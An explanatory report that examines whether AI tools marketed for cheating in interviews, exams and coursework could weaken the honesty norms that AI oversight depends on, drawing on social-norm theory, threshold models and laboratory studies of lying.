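# Do AI products sold for cheating weaken the honesty that AI oversight depends on?

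## The claim, and how a norm of honesty could weaken

AI oversight means checking how developers build AI systems and how people use them. Companies do some of this themselves, and auditors, governments and the public do the rest. Much of it depends on people telling the truth, such as the engineer who writes up a failed safety test or the contractor who answers an auditor's questions. It also depends on whistleblowing, in which an insider reports wrongdoing to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it.

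Some companies, including Cluely, have advertised AI products as a way to get through interviews, exams and meetings with help that nobody else can see. In this report, a cheating tool is an AI product that its maker sells or advertises for passing off its help as the user's own work, or for hiding that help from detection. The worry is that selling deception openly makes it look ordinary, and that some of the people who get used to it will hold jobs where oversight depends on their honesty.

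For the worry to come true, five things have to hold:

1. Cheating tools reach many people and present deception as normal.
2. People who meet the tools or their advertising cheat more, or come to believe that others do.
3. The change spills over into different settings, for example from a job interview to an incident report.
4. It reaches the people whose reports AI oversight needs.
5. It is large enough to matter beside pay, law and fear of retaliation, which also decide whether someone speaks up.

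No study has yet tested the whole chain. Each of the five steps depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain is less likely than any single step. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. At 50% per step, it has about a 3% chance. If a late step fails, the harm from earlier steps remains, so cheating tools could ruin take-home exams without affecting incident reports.

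### Norms as beliefs about other people

Psychologists use the word "norm" in two senses, which *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) argues researchers must keep separate. A descriptive norm is what people believe others in their group do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe those others approve or condemn. A student can think that most of her classmates use hidden help in exams and also that most of them would condemn it. The descriptive norm then encourages her to cheat, because if everyone does it, it presumably works, while the injunctive norm discourages her because she expects disapproval. According to the theory, the norm she is paying attention to when she decides has the stronger influence.

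The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, built a stricter account from similar materials. Take a rule such as "report your results truthfully" and a kind of situation in which breaking it would pay. On her definition the rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it, provided that they hold two beliefs:

- that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation);
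- that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation), to which some people must add the belief that those others may punish a breach.

Because the preference is conditional, such a norm can collapse without anyone's values changing. Bicchieri imagines asking a man who tells the truth almost automatically whether he would still do so if people systematically lied. He has probably never considered it, and he may well answer that it would be stupid to continue. He need not feel guilty about lying either, because in her account people feel guilty only about violating demands they accept as legitimate, and someone whom others have often lied to may not accept that they can legitimately demand honesty from him.

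Someone who holds honesty as a moral norm has reasons for it that do not depend on how many others comply, so news that half the applicants for a job cheated gives that person no reason to join them. Bicchieri concedes, however, that even deep commitments can waver where violations are accepted and happen daily. Much of the disagreement about cheating tools is about how many people hold honesty this way. If most people are honest only when they believe others are, advertising that changes that belief can change their conduct, but it can't do much if most are honest unconditionally. The same engineer may also be honest in job interviews only if others are, but honest in a safety test regardless of what others do.

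Cheating is usually hidden. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private conduct may outlast actual compliance because nobody sees the breaches, and may then decay very quickly once the extent of the breaches becomes public. An advertising campaign built on the idea that everyone already cheats works as that kind of publicity, whether or not the idea is accurate. She also argues that, with fashions, the perception of a critical mass often changes behaviour even when no critical mass exists, and that a small, vocal minority can create this perception. But fashions are an easier case than honesty, because following them suits people's own interest and nobody feels obliged to do it. Bicchieri uses the term "descriptive norm" only for cases like fashions, which is narrower than the usual sense.

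### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a firm discovers that more applicants cheat in its video interviews than did two years ago. Several quite different things could have happened.

Cheating may simply have become easier. With a tool that listens to the question and displays an answer, an applicant needs no accomplice and little skill, so people who were always willing to cheat now do. Their beliefs about other applicants, and about right and wrong, need not have changed. If the firm moves its interviews to a room without computers, cheating should return to its old rate.

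Applicants may instead have come to think that more of their rivals cheat. This is a change in the descriptive norm, and the belief can simply be wrong. An honest applicant who believes that everyone else has hidden help may conclude that honesty is now a disadvantage.

The norm could also weaken if people disapprove less of cheating. The applicant then expects no contempt from friends who find out, and may feel none for others who cheat. This can happen even if estimates of how many people cheat don't change.

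The last possibility is that the meaning of "cheating" has narrowed. An applicant who thinks using hidden prompts is like using a calculator can sincerely condemn cheating and still use the prompts. This could make surveys misleading, because fewer people might answer yes to "have you cheated?" while the conduct became more common.

Some of these changes are more likely than others to spread to other situations. Software that feeds someone interview answers does not make it easier to keep quiet about a failed safety test. Someone who comes to believe that rival applicants cheat need not believe the same of colleagues in a laboratory. A general loss of disapproval seems more likely to spread, and research on littering offers a little evidence for this. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993) found that drawing people's attention to the injunctive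 norm against littering reduced littering even in a different place from the reminder. Drawing attention to the descriptive norm had a much less general effect. The experiments strengthened a norm rather than weakening one, and the stakes were low, so they only weakly suggest that a loss of disapproval would spread.

### A worked example with thresholds

Beliefs about others can reinforce themselves, and small differences can then produce large ones. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gave the standard way to calculate this. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must already be doing something before that person joins in. Granovetter illustrated this with a crowd of 100 people whose riot thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the process continues until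 all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share taking part at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the share taking part stops changing when F(r) = r.

Here is how this could apply to cheating, using invented numbers. Of 100 people, 10 always cheat. Another 10 cheat if they believe at least 15% of the group does, and 30 more if they believe at least 25% does. The remaining 50 never cheat.

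| Share that people believe cheats | Number who then cheat |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | 10 |
| From 15% to just under 25% | 20 |
| 25% or more | 50 |

If everyone's beliefs are accurate, the cheating rate stays at 10%. If a campaign then convinces everyone that 20% cheat, ten more people start, which raises the true rate to 20% and makes the campaign's claim true. The rate stays there after the campaign ends, because accurate beliefs now support it. If the campaign instead convinces everyone that 30% cheat, the rate jumps to 50% and stays there. A belief that 12% cheat crosses nobody's threshold, so the rate stays at 10%.

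The effect also depends on how many people the campaign persuades. If it persuades only one person in ten, spread evenly across the groups, that 30% cheat, four extra people cheat and the true rate rises to 14%. It falls back to 10% once everyone learns the true rate. If the campaign persuades half of the people, 20 extra people cheat and the true rate rises to 30%, then climbs to 50% without further campaigning.

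Ease alone can set off the same process, even when no advertisement has misled anyone and beliefs stay accurate. If a convenient tool turns five of the people who never cheated into people who always do, the rate rises to 15%. The ten people whose threshold is 15% then start cheating, which raises the rate to 25%. At that rate the next thirty start too, and cheating settles at 55%.

Nobody has measured these thresholds, and a group with slightly different ones would not move at all. Granovetter's two crowds behave differently even though their members are almost identical, so he concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what the group does. Neither a sudden rise in cheating nor a flat rate would prove whether people still valued honesty. The simple model also assumes that everyone responds equally to everyone else. Granovetter relaxed this by counting friends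 double, so that a person who sees 48 of 100 people rioting, 15 of them among his 20 friends, behaves as if 52.5% were. People who work on AI safety presumably watch one another more closely than they watch job applicants on social media, so cheating among those applicants might not spread to them.

### How experimenters measure lying

Much of the evidence on whether such beliefs matter comes from two laboratory tasks. In one, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in disguise*, had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the result they reported. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but can detect lying across the group by comparing the reports with the known odds of a fair die.

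Suppose a six pays best and 40% of participants report one. About one sixth of participants, or 17%, should have rolled a six. Assume they all reported it, and let p be the share of the others who falsely claimed a six. Then 1/6 + (5/6)p = 0.40, so p = 0.28, or 28%. With 100 participants, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 16% to 40%. The estimate also misses partial lies, such as reporting a five after rolling a one. Partial lying is common. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 20% of their inexperienced participants lied as much as they could, 39% were fully honest, and many of the rest exaggerated without claiming the highest payoff.

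The matrix task measures lying about performance. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) describes a version in which participants get 20 grids of twelve numbers and have four or five minutes to find the two numbers in each grid that add up to 10. In one group, the experimenter checks the answers. In another, participants count their own correct answers, keep the worksheet and hand in only the total. Participants are randomly assigned to the groups, so any difference in average scores should be due to cheating. In one experiment, which paid 50 cents a grid, the checked group averaged 3.5 grids and the unchecked group 6.2, an average overclaim of 2.7.

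Both tasks measure whether people will make a small false claim for a small gain paid from a research budget. Neither involves volunteering an unwelcome truth about an employer.

### Why the norm might hold

Mazar and colleagues proposed a theory of dishonesty, called self-concept maintenance, in which other people's behavior plays little role. Under this theory, people cheat for money, but only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Of 791 participants who had the chance to cheat in the main experiments, only five cheated by the maximum. One of the tests behind the theory, which used moral reminders, later failed to replicate, according to the page on *The Dishonesty of Honest People* by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research.

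If an inner standard limits how much people cheat, hearing about other people should not change that limit, at least in the short run. Mazar and colleagues tested this with 108 students, telling some that the average student solved four grids and others that the average was eight. Students who could cheat claimed 4.5 grids in the first case and 4.8 in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test is weaker than it sounds because a student who hears that others average eight may conclude that the others are good at sums, and never think of cheating. Mazar and colleagues also allowed that other people's conduct might slowly change a person's standards, which a single session would miss.

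The theory does allow one way for cheating tools to weaken honesty. The width of the band depends on how easily people can describe an act in kinder terms. It is easier to take a ten-cent pencil from a friend than to take ten cents from the friend's wallet to buy one. A product that presents hidden answers as "assistance" offers such a description. The theory therefore gives little reason to fear the belief that everyone cheats, but more reason to fear a change in what counts as cheating.

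Recoil from a bad example might also slow the weakening of a norm, because the example can remind onlookers of a rule they care about. Cialdini and colleagues had a stooge drop a handbill in a parking garage as visitors walked back to their cars. When the garage was already full of litter, 54% of those who saw him then littered, against 32% of those who had not seen anyone litter. In a clean garage, those who saw him littered less, 6% against 14%. If that pattern held for cheating, a brazen advertisement in a mostly honest profession might strengthen the norm of honesty. However, the drop in the clean garage was not statistically significant, and neither was a similar dip in a second study, where 18% littered on a clean path and 10% on a path with one handbill on it. FORRT's *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which even a single piece of litter could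 lead people to drop more.

People seem, on average, to follow the example they see when deciding whether to lie. In *Conforming with peers in honesty and cooperation* (Isler and Gächter, 2022), participants thought of a number, saw a random one, and could claim 50 cents if the two matched. Participants who saw a stranger's total number of claims went on to claim more themselves if they had guessed too low, and less if they had guessed too high. The effect was small: seeing a stranger with 20 claims instead of none raised a participant's own total by about two. Prior beliefs mattered a great deal, and 58% of those who saw a stranger's total had guessed too high. People who already suspect widespread cheating may learn nothing new from an advertisement, and accurate figures could make some people more honest.

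Punishment can also sustain a norm. Some of Bicchieri's conditional followers comply only because others might punish them, and public advertising for a cheating tool alerts employers and examiners as well as customers. In the threshold example, suppose employers start to catch a few offenders, and the ten people who needed a 15% cheating rate before they would cheat now need 25%. A campaign that convinces everyone that 20% of people cheat then has no effect, though one that convinces them that 30% do still leads to an actual rate of 50%. How strongly people respond to the risk of detection is uncertain. Mazar and colleagues varied that risk in a 50-question quiz. One group handed in its original answers with its claimed score, while another shredded everything and took its pay from a jar. Both groups claimed about 36 correct answers on average, compared with 32.6 for participants whose answers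 the experimenter checked. But none of them risked losing a job or a degree, as someone caught by an employer or a university might.

### A model in which moral AI does the damage

So far, the suspected cause of weaker honesty has been a tool that helps people deceive. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 20 November 2026) describes how AI that behaves well could make a population more selfish.

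The model pairs people at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both do well if both cooperate but each does better by defecting. Some players are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation and so cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to cooperate. Nobody can see which type their partner is. Each player picks an AI to act for them, and their partner sees the choice. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Both are free. Over time, whichever type of player earns more money becomes more common.

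In Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The benefit b is 3. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. Below that level everyone defects and both types get 1, so nothing selects against the conditional cooperators. Moral AI makes a promise to cooperate believable, which allows some cooperation once conditional cooperators exceed one sixth of the population.

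If conditional cooperators make up a third of the population, the model's formula implies that 60% of them choose moral AI, and no selfish players do. Selfish players exploit those who choose it and earn 1.8 on average, while conditional cooperators average 1.16. The share of conditional cooperators therefore shrinks until it reaches one sixth, half its starting level. At that point nobody uses moral AI any more, and cooperation ends.

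The model does not directly support the worry about cheating tools. Ao and Wu say that the effect is evolutionary and that no individual's morals erode. Each person keeps the same preferences within an interaction, while the mix of people changes. The model does not include exposure to advertisements. It also assumes that partners can see which AI a person uses, which fits cheating tools badly because their makers sell concealment. When Ao and Wu let partners see the choice only some of the time, the loss of cooperators stops sooner, provided the choice remains visible often enough.

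The result depends heavily on the assumption that people must deal with whomever they meet. If players can refuse a partner, one possible outcome is that everyone, including selfish players, adopts moral AI and refuses anyone who has not. Selfish players and cooperators then earn the same, and the cooperators stop losing ground. Outcomes that favour selfish players are also possible, and the model does not determine which outcome a real population would reach.

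## AI products advertised for cheating

The best-documented cheating tool was first built for coding interviews, in which applicants for programming jobs solve problems live while an interviewer watches. Roy Lee, then a Columbia University sophomore, told WNYC that he had spent 600 hours practising for these interviews (*Best of 2025*, 2025). He then built Interview Coder, which read the problem from the applicant's screen, got an answer from a chatbot and displayed it where the interviewer could not see it. Lee posted a video of himself using it on an Amazon test and sold subscriptions for $60 a month, according to Gizmodo's *He Built a Tool to Get Around Big Tech's Recruiting Process*. He says several companies offered him jobs.

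Columbia suspended Lee in March 2025 for publishing documents from his disciplinary record and a video of his hearing, according to the notice he posted online, which Gizmodo quotes. News stories usually attribute the suspension to the tool, but Lee says he got only academic probation for that. Columbia would not comment, citing student privacy law. The case is therefore weak evidence of how severely universities punish people who make cheating tools.

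### From "cheat on everything" to meeting notes

Lee and another student, Neel Shanmugam, left Columbia and launched Cluely on 20 April 2025 with the slogan "cheat on everything" and $5.3 million from investors. In *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool*, Morris (2025) describes a program that reads the user's screen, listens to the conversation and shows answers in a window hidden from the other party. It cost $20 a month or $100 a year, and the company offered it for interviews, exams and sales calls. In the launch video, Lee used it to bluff his way through a date, though he later said dates were "not a real use case".

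The product did less than the advertising promised. A reporter for 404 Media (2025) tried it in a mock job interview with a colleague and waited about 20 seconds for each answer. The answers were roughly what ChatGPT would have given him in a browser. Lee said cutting the delay was the company's top priority.

Investors were paying for attention as well as software. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Cluely's next funding round. Its page for the podcast *Building Cluely* (Lee, Kim, Torenberg and Lee, 2025) advertises a startup that "raised $15M in 10 Weeks" and lists "Why virality is Cluely's moat" among the topics, a moat being an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Lee told 404 Media that the slogan was "a viral hook", and told WNYC that it was "just meant to be provocative". He may well not believe that people should cheat on everything, but any effect on norms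 would depend on what viewers took from the slogan, and most of them never heard his explanation.

The company later moved towards software that takes notes in meetings, which can be used with everyone's knowledge. *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year* (Speak, 2026) mentions slowing web traffic and unfavourable product tests among the reasons to doubt the company at that time. The move might mean that open deception was a poor long-term business, or only that companies pay more than students do.

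In July 2025 Lee told the news site TechCrunch that Cluely's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had doubled in a week to $7 million. On 5 March 2026 he wrote on X that this was false and called it "the only blatantly dishonest thing I've said publicly online". TelecomLive's *Silicon Valley's hottest AI metric is also its least trusted* reports that he gave the true figure as $5.2 million, which would make the original claim about a third too high. The corrected figure also comes from Lee, and no outside audit of it has appeared.

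### Tools for coursework

Students can now buy several kinds of products that hide AI use. Humanizers reword AI-written text to sound less like a chatbot. Autotypers slowly type a finished essay into a document, adding fake typos and corrections, because many teachers check a document's editing history. A New York Times investigation, shortened and reprinted by the Oman Observer as *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), found a fiercely competitive market for both.

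Making such a tool no longer requires a substantial company. *AI Cheating Is Becoming Impossible to Detect* (2026), a post on the partisan blog HotAir, quotes passages from the Times investigation reporting that a professor's teenage son made the autotyper Typeflo.

The newest products do the coursework themselves. Silent Student, from the Wyoming startup Eldorado Ignition, began recruiting college students around September 2026 with the slogan "Your nights, back". According to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026), once the student logs in to a school account and picks a course, the software finds the assignments and fills in the answers. It can also write essays, which the student approves before submission. In the company's demonstration, it finished a mock assignment in 3 minutes 33 seconds and got all eight questions right. It costs $11.99 to $49.99 a month. The company argues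 that students learn little from repetitive assignments, that many already used AI for them, and that responsibility rests with the student.

Promises that AI-written work won't be detected deserve some doubt. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four AI-text detectors on a large collection of human and AI writing. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, and it remained mostly accurate on text altered by a humanizer. It was also the only detector that could reliably catch AI text while falsely flagging no more than 0.5% of human writing. The other detectors' results on humanized text varied from case to case. The test is from August 2025, so newer humanizers may do better. Text detectors also can't verify whether an editing history is genuine.

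### How companies promoted them

The Times found that by June 2026, videos promoting humanizers and autotypers were all over TikTok and YouTube, and only some were labelled as advertisements. Carter Smith, a technology influencer, showed his followers how an app called Grubby AI could make a ChatGPT essay look typed by hand. He did not label that video as an advertisement, though he had earlier identified himself as a paid partner of the company. *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how a marketer for GPTZero, which sells AI detection but can also write a full paper with citations, invented a teaching assistant on TikTok to promote it to students.

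The publication Indicator found thousands of videos, mostly on TikTok, in which young people praised AI study apps without revealing that they were paid. One account had posted more than 100 videos recommending the app Jenni AI. The caption on one of them says that ChatGPT's telltale punctuation will get students expelled and that they should use "a proper ai" instead.

Undisclosed advertising can affect the descriptive norm, which is what students believe other students do. Viewers can discount a company's boast that everyone cheats as a sales pitch, but the same message looks like evidence of what students do when it seems to come from another student. Disclosure rules could therefore weaken this effect even if the products stayed on sale.

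Established firms were in the market too. Grammarly, known as a writing checker, sells professors a tool that checks a document's history for AI misconduct. The same app generates text, humanizes it and replaces phrases that might alert a detector. Grammarly tells students to cite any AI text they use, but in one TikTok post it invites them to "spot AI phrasing and choose edits that feel true to you". Tech Brew reported that Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, bought GPTZero in the summer of 2026. Superhuman's head of education, Jenny Maxwell, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end" and estimated that cheating makes up about 10% of students' AI use.

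Perplexity, an AI search company, went further and then retreated. In September 2025 it offered students free access to its Comet browser, which can format citations but can also complete an entire assignment. Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) objected that Perplexity's advertisements encouraged students to cheat. When a student showed Comet doing coursework, the chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied "Absolutely don't do this" (Roytburg, 2025, *Perplexity's 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI*). By June 2026 Perplexity had dropped one of its advertising agencies. A spokesman quoted in the Oman Observer accused the agency of having "taken liberties" in pursuit of engagement, but at least one of the offending videos came from Perplexity's own Facebook page, according to Watkins in *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI*. The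 retreat suggests that openly promoting cheating can still hurt a large company, which fits an injunctive norm against cheating that has weakened less than the advertisements imply.

### Whether "cheating" is only a label

Lee's main defence is that people will stop seeing the use of Cluely as cheating. "If we win, nobody will think this is cheating," he told 404 Media, adding that the company was doing "a lot of reframing around what exactly defines cheating". Morris quotes a blunter version from the company's manifesto: "So, start cheating. Because when everyone does, no one is." Lee also compares Cluely to the calculator, which he says people once marched against and now carry in their pockets.

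Lee is right that rules about help change, and some should. Gizmodo notes that coding interviews usually pose problems a programmer will never meet on the job. Columbia lets students use AI if their professor explicitly permits it. Colleges had begun replacing ChatGPT bans with lessons in "AI literacy" by September 2025, according to Gecker (2025), in *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy' as colleges scramble*. Anand Rao, a communications professor at the University of Mary Washington, expects honour policies to adapt, and the WNYC reporter who interviewed him wondered whether disclosing how one used a tool might be enough. The reporter had done this himself: with his editor's permission, he asked ChatGPT for questions to put to Lee, and he told his listeners about it. (None of its suggestions was any use.)

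The calculator is a poor comparison for hidden help, though, because an examiner can see a calculator and ban it, allow it or set harder questions. Cluely's window did not show up in recordings or even screenshots, so the interviewer had no such choice. Silent Student's maker reserves the right to close the accounts of professors and teaching assistants without notice. If interviewers and professors had agreed to the help, nobody would need to hide it from them. Institutions that openly revise their rules don't always move toward Lee's position. In May 2026 Queen's University in Canada announced that handing a whole assignment to AI counts as ghostwriting, even in classes that allow AI.

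A simple test for telling the two kinds of product apart is whether customers would still want the product if the other party knew about it. They would still want meeting notes, but not an autotyper, because its invented typos have no use except to mislead a reader about how someone wrote the essay.

There is a better version of the manifesto's argument. If every applicant used hidden help and every interviewer knew it, a good answer would no longer deceive anyone. But it would no longer tell the interviewer anything either. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants can solve a problem alone, and hidden help always works:

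- If nobody cheats, 40 people pass and all of them are competent.
- If half of the other 60 cheat, 70 pass and 57% of them are competent.
- If all 60 cheat, everyone passes, and the employer might as well pick at random.

Honest applicants also lose. If the employer picks ten hires at random from those who pass, a competent applicant's chance of being hired falls from 25% to 14% in the second case. By the third case, "cheating" may be the wrong word, but the test no longer works. An auditor reading incident reports would have the same problem, since a report that everyone knows is unreliable is useless even though it deceives nobody.

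Lee told WNYC that he would not be surprised if 99% or even 100% of Columbia undergraduates used AI when they weren't allowed to. The reporter, who had recently been a graduate student there, guessed about half. Neither had a survey to go on, and the gap between their guesses shows that a confident claim could greatly change what people believe about how common cheating is.

### The objection that "help" is worse

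George Cusack, who directs academic AI initiatives at Carleton College, finds apps openly marketed for cheating "less problematic than the ones marketed as 'help,'" such as Grammarly. He told the Times that Grammarly's makers sell it to students as a benign helper when it is "a suite of tools that will do everything for you".

Mazar and colleagues' theory of self-concept maintenance somewhat supports this. If people cheat only as much as they can while still feeling honest, a student who would never buy something called a cheating tool might let a writing assistant produce most of an essay. Familiar brands also reach students who would not go looking for an autotyper. But Cluely's slogan presents deception as acceptable, which selling a product as help does not, so it seems the more direct threat to the injunctive norm. Grammarly's marketing is more likely to blur what counts as cheating.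 Cusack's remark is one educator's judgement, and he did not claim to have measured either effect.

His objection also makes the size of the market harder to judge. Grammarly's humanizer fits the definition of a cheating tool when the company sells it for hiding AI text, but its spelling checker does not, and the same subscription can cover both. Some honest students also pay $10 to $20 a month for humanizers and detectors because detectors sometimes flag work they wrote themselves.

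### How many people the tools reach

Most public figures on reach count something other than people who cheated.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 free sign-ups and 700 paying customers for Cluely, April 2025 | Lee, to 404 Media | Accounts within days of launch |
| $5.2 million in annual recurring revenue for Cluely, summer 2025 | Lee, in his 2026 correction | Subscriptions from individuals and companies |
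| More than 10 million views of Cluely's launch video | 404 Media, from X | Views, including those by critics |
| 6.5 million TikTok followers of Carter Smith | The Times, quoted by HotAir | Followers, not viewers of the Grubby AI video |
| Almost 500,000 views of a Grubby AI video | HotAir | Views |
| Thousands of undisclosed videos for AI study apps | Indicator | Videos, not viewers or buyers |

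If Lee's launch figures are right, fewer than one account in a hundred was paying. At the launch prices, his later revenue figure of $5.2 million would mean about 22,000 subscribers if all paid monthly, or 52,000 if all paid yearly. The number of individual subscribers must have been lower, because companies supplied part of the revenue. Far more people saw the advertising than paid for the product. Silent Student's user numbers are not public.

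The first of the five steps is therefore partly supported. Companies sell these tools, investors have funded them, and videos presenting hidden help as ordinary have had millions of views. But this evidence can't show whether any viewers changed their minds. Many people who reacted to Cluely's launch video were appalled, and someone who subscribed may already have been cheating for years. To find an effect on norms, researchers would have to compare the later beliefs or conduct of similar people who did and did not see such messages.

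## Laboratory experiments on whether cheating spreads

Nobody seems to have shown people an advertisement for a cheating tool and then measured whether they lied more. Psychologists and economists have studied something simpler, the contagion of dishonesty, in which people cheat more because they see or learn that others cheat. If real cheats have little influence on the people around them, an advertisement probably has little too, but if their influence is large, its size gives a rough idea of what an advertisement could do.

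### The actor who finished too fast

In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (2009), Gino, Ayal and Ariely gave the matrix task to 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student started with $10 in an envelope, kept 50 cents for every grid solved and returned the rest. The experimenter checked the answers only in the control sessions. In the other sessions, students scored themselves and shredded their worksheets.

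In some of the shredder sessions, a hired actor posed as a student. About a minute after the start, he stood up and said loudly that he had solved everything, which was plainly impossible. The experimenter told him he could go if he had no money to return, and he left with the full $10. Depending on the session, he wore either a plain T-shirt, so the others would take him for a fellow student, or a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt, which made him an outsider.

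Students who saw the actor in the plain shirt claimed more grids than students who could cheat but saw no actor, while those who saw him in the Pittsburgh shirt claimed fewer. Nine of the 37 students in the plain-shirt sessions claimed all 20 grids, as he had, compared with one of the 28 in the Pittsburgh sessions.

Gino and colleagues concluded that students took a fellow student's behaviour as a sign of what people like them do, and distanced themselves from an outsider's. Comparing the results for the actor's two shirts helps to distinguish this explanation from two others. If he had only taught students that cheating was safe, they should have cheated more whichever shirt he wore, and if he had only made them think about honesty, they should have cheated less in both cases.

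In a second experiment, with 92 business students, the actor only asked aloud during the instructions whether cheating was allowed, and the experimenter said it was up to him. Students then cheated less than those who had heard no question, even though the answer suggested that nobody would stop them. Gino and colleagues think the question reminded students of their own standards. If so, a slogan like "cheat on everything" might put some people off by naming the act, while an app sold as writing help would not. But the students may also have cheated less because the odd exchange led them to guess that the experiment was about cheating.

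Both experiments are smaller than their student counts suggest, because Gino and colleagues assigned whole sessions to conditions, not individual students. The first experiment had only 12 sessions, or about three per condition, and the second had six, or about two per condition. Students in the same room can watch each other, so one bold cheat could have raised the scores of a whole session. The statistical tests nevertheless treated each student as an independent observation. Gino and colleagues found no significant differences between sessions, but with so few sessions, their check could easily have missed real ones.

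### Missing data and indirect support

Nobody can now recheck the results against the original data. Many Co-Authors' *Paper #135* is an entry on a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record the source of the data in their joint papers. Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely both answered that they had never had the raw data for either experiment and that no data were available to reproduce the results. Ayal wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data, and Ariely wrote that he didn't know. The missing data are not evidence of wrongdoing in the 2009 paper, but they matter more than usual because journals have retracted other papers by Gino and Ariely over data problems.

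A direct replication, using the same procedure with new participants, could settle much of this, but none appears to have been published. The closest is a 2026 study by Martuza and Aslan, which the FLoRA Replication Atlas' page for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* lists as a "registered conceptual replication", without giving its result. A conceptual replication uses a different procedure to test the same idea, so it can't show whether the 2009 figures are right.

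In a reply dated August 2023, Ayal argued that other studies support the main finding conceptually. He cited three:

- the littering experiments by Cialdini and colleagues, in which people who saw someone litter in a clean place littered less;
- a 2019 study by Aksoy and Palma, in which people cheated more when members of their own group could see them than when outsiders could;
- a 2022 study by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall, in which immoral behaviour by a member of one's own group encouraged the same in others, while immoral behaviour by an outsider made them behave better.

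The littering experiments give weak support, because the drop in littering in the clean garage was not statistically significant and the experimenters did not vary which group the litterer belonged to. (Gino and colleagues' paper describes the result backwards, with more littering in the clean setting and less in the dirty one.) Aksoy and Palma's result, as Ayal describes it, is about who is watching the cheat and does not show that watching a cheat changes the watcher.

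Vives and colleagues come much closer. But Ayal adds that in their study people followed their own group's example only when the behaviour was not too extreme. That is hard to square with an actor who took the largest possible sum after one minute. If that limit is real, a companion who quietly pads a score may encourage more cheating than a start-up founder who boasts of cheating at everything.

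*Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts*, a 2024 paper with experiments on supporters of Trump and Biden, gives a reason to think that an outsider's cheating could make people less honest rather than more. On a polarised matter such as wearing masks, people may do the reverse of what their opponents do. But both sides condemn lying for money, so someone who learns that the other side lies may infer that their own side is laxer than they had thought, and lie more. On this argument, the effect depends on whether people expect the two groups to share a norm, as students at two universities in one city presumably do.

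### Telling people how much others lied

An actor who cheats changes several things at once, because he shows participants that cheating is possible, that nobody punishes it and that one can do it cheerfully. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of information by telling participants how much others lied, usually without any contact with those others.

In an early experiment by Rauhut (2013), as summarised by Isler and Gächter, participants repeatedly did a die-roll task and learned how their group had behaved. The information had no clear effect overall, but people who had underestimated the group's dishonesty became more dishonest, and those who had overestimated it became more honest.

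*Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021) cites four later studies in which informing people about others' behaviour also had at most a weak effect on average dishonesty. They include Diekmann and colleagues (2015) and Abeler and colleagues (2019).

Le Maux and colleagues then ran a larger test of their own, with 560 people at the University of Rennes. In each of 20 rounds, participants clicked on one of six boxes to reveal a number from one to six, and reported the number for payment. Unlike in the usual die-roll task, the experimenters could see the true number, so they knew who had lied. Participants were in fixed groups of five. Some learned after every round what percentage of the other four had reported correctly, and the rest did not. The experimenters also varied the pay for each round, which ranged from 10 to 60 cents at the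 lowest level and from €4 to €24 at the highest. They also paid participants for accurate guesses about how many others lied.

| Participants | Lied without information | Lied with information |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay | 32% | 34% |
| High pay | 32% | 35% |
| Very high pay | 20% | 23% |
| Those who overestimated others' lying | 48% | 40% |
| Those who underestimated others' lying | 13% | 28% |

At each level of pay, information raised lying by two or three percentage points, but this effect is uncertain. When Le Maux and colleagues allowed for people in the same group influencing each other, its statistical significance was borderline, and it became insignificant once they also controlled for participants' characteristics and attitudes.

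Information barely changed the total number of lies, but it seems to have moved many people from complete honesty to occasional lying, which is more worrying than the averages. The share of participants who never lied when lying would have paid was 46% without information and 31% with it. The share who lied at every opportunity stayed at about 10%.

### Why the average is small

Le Maux and colleagues explain the weak average with a simple model. People pay a psychological cost when they lie, and the cost is lower if they think many others lie too. A participant's belief about others is a mixture of an initial guess and the latest facts:

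belief = α × (true share of liars last round) + (1 − α) × (initial guess)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, says how much the person responds to the facts. Without information it is zero. If everyone keeps adjusting until the share of liars settles down, information changes that share by

α/(1 − α) × (share who lie without information − average initial guess).

If people on average underestimate how much others lie, telling them the true amount increases lying, and if they overestimate it, telling them reduces lying. If their guesses are right on average, some people still lie more and others less, but the total stays the same.

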